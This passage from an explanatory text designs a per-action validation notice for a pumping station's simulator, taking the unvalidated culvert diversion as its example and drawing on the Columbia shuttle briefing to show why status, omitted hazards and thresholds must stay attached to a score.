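A general disclaimer for the station might read: "Simulated results are estimates and may differ from actual results. Operators should use their own judgement." This applies equally to all four actions, so it gives the operator no reason to treat the diversion differently from partial pumping. It also contains nothing operators could base their judgement on.

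A notice for this action could read as follows:

| Item | Action D: divert through the old culvert |
|---|---|
| Status | NOT VALIDATED FOR THIS ACTION. The simulator does not include the culvert. |
| Simulator | A simplified model of the tank level and electricity cost. |
| Number of futures | One, from a single rainfall forecast. No error range is available for this action. |
| Omitted hazards | Culvert collapse, and damage anywhere else in the works. The zero penalty covers tank overflow only. |
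| Validated range | Storms up to 30 mm, starting levels of 10 to 80 cm, up to 25 minutes ahead, actions A, B and C only. |
| Past predictions | Two uses in the last 200 similar storms. The culvert held both times. Nobody compared predicted levels or savings with results. |
| What would change the ranking | If the culvert's chance of collapse is above about 8%, partial pumping is better. Nobody has estimated this chance. An inspection would help. |
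| If you reject this action | Do not simply take the next one. Delayed pumping, ranked second, has a 42% chance of overflow. Partial pumping, ranked third, has a 2% chance. |

The status line comes first because an operator in a hurry may read only that line. On the Columbia slide, the corresponding fact was at the bottom, under a title that suggested the opposite.

The line on past predictions gives the number of uses because "no failures on record" alone would be too reassuring. After only two successes, the chance of collapse could still be as high as 78% at the usual 95% confidence level.

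The notice gives the 8% threshold because an operator who can't estimate the exact chance of collapse may still be able to judge whether one in twelve is plausible for a culvert of that age. With the threshold, the operator can also see what information would settle the question. Columbia's engineers wanted pictures of the wing to settle whether it was damaged. A manager will find it harder to treat a missing check as optional if the notice lists it.

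The last line is needed because a warning about one action can push operators towards a worse one, in this case delayed pumping. So every action needs its own notice, although the one for partial pumping can be brief: "Validated for this storm. Predicted peak 90 cm, typical error 5 cm. About one such storm in 44 overflows the tank."

Software can fill in most lines of the notice, taking the status and validated range from the boundary check and the past predictions from the station's log. People have to write the list of omitted hazards. If nobody had thought of a collapse, the notice would still show that the diversion was outside the validated range. When the ranker declines to recommend an action, the notice should give the reason, so that the operator can tell a near tie from an untested action. A simpler display could show a single verdict, like the card in *SimVerity* that tells the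 user to clear, abstain or escalate, with the details one click away.

The notice also has to stay with the score. At NASA, people passed on the engineers' conclusion but left out the caveats, because nothing kept the two together. The station could store the score and the status line as a single entry, so that shift logs, emails and summaries for managers always show "11, not validated". After each diversion, someone would add the measured level, the actual saving and the state of the culvert. If an inspection found the culvert sound, the engineers would update the notice too, because operators who saw an outdated warning would learn to ignore the next one.
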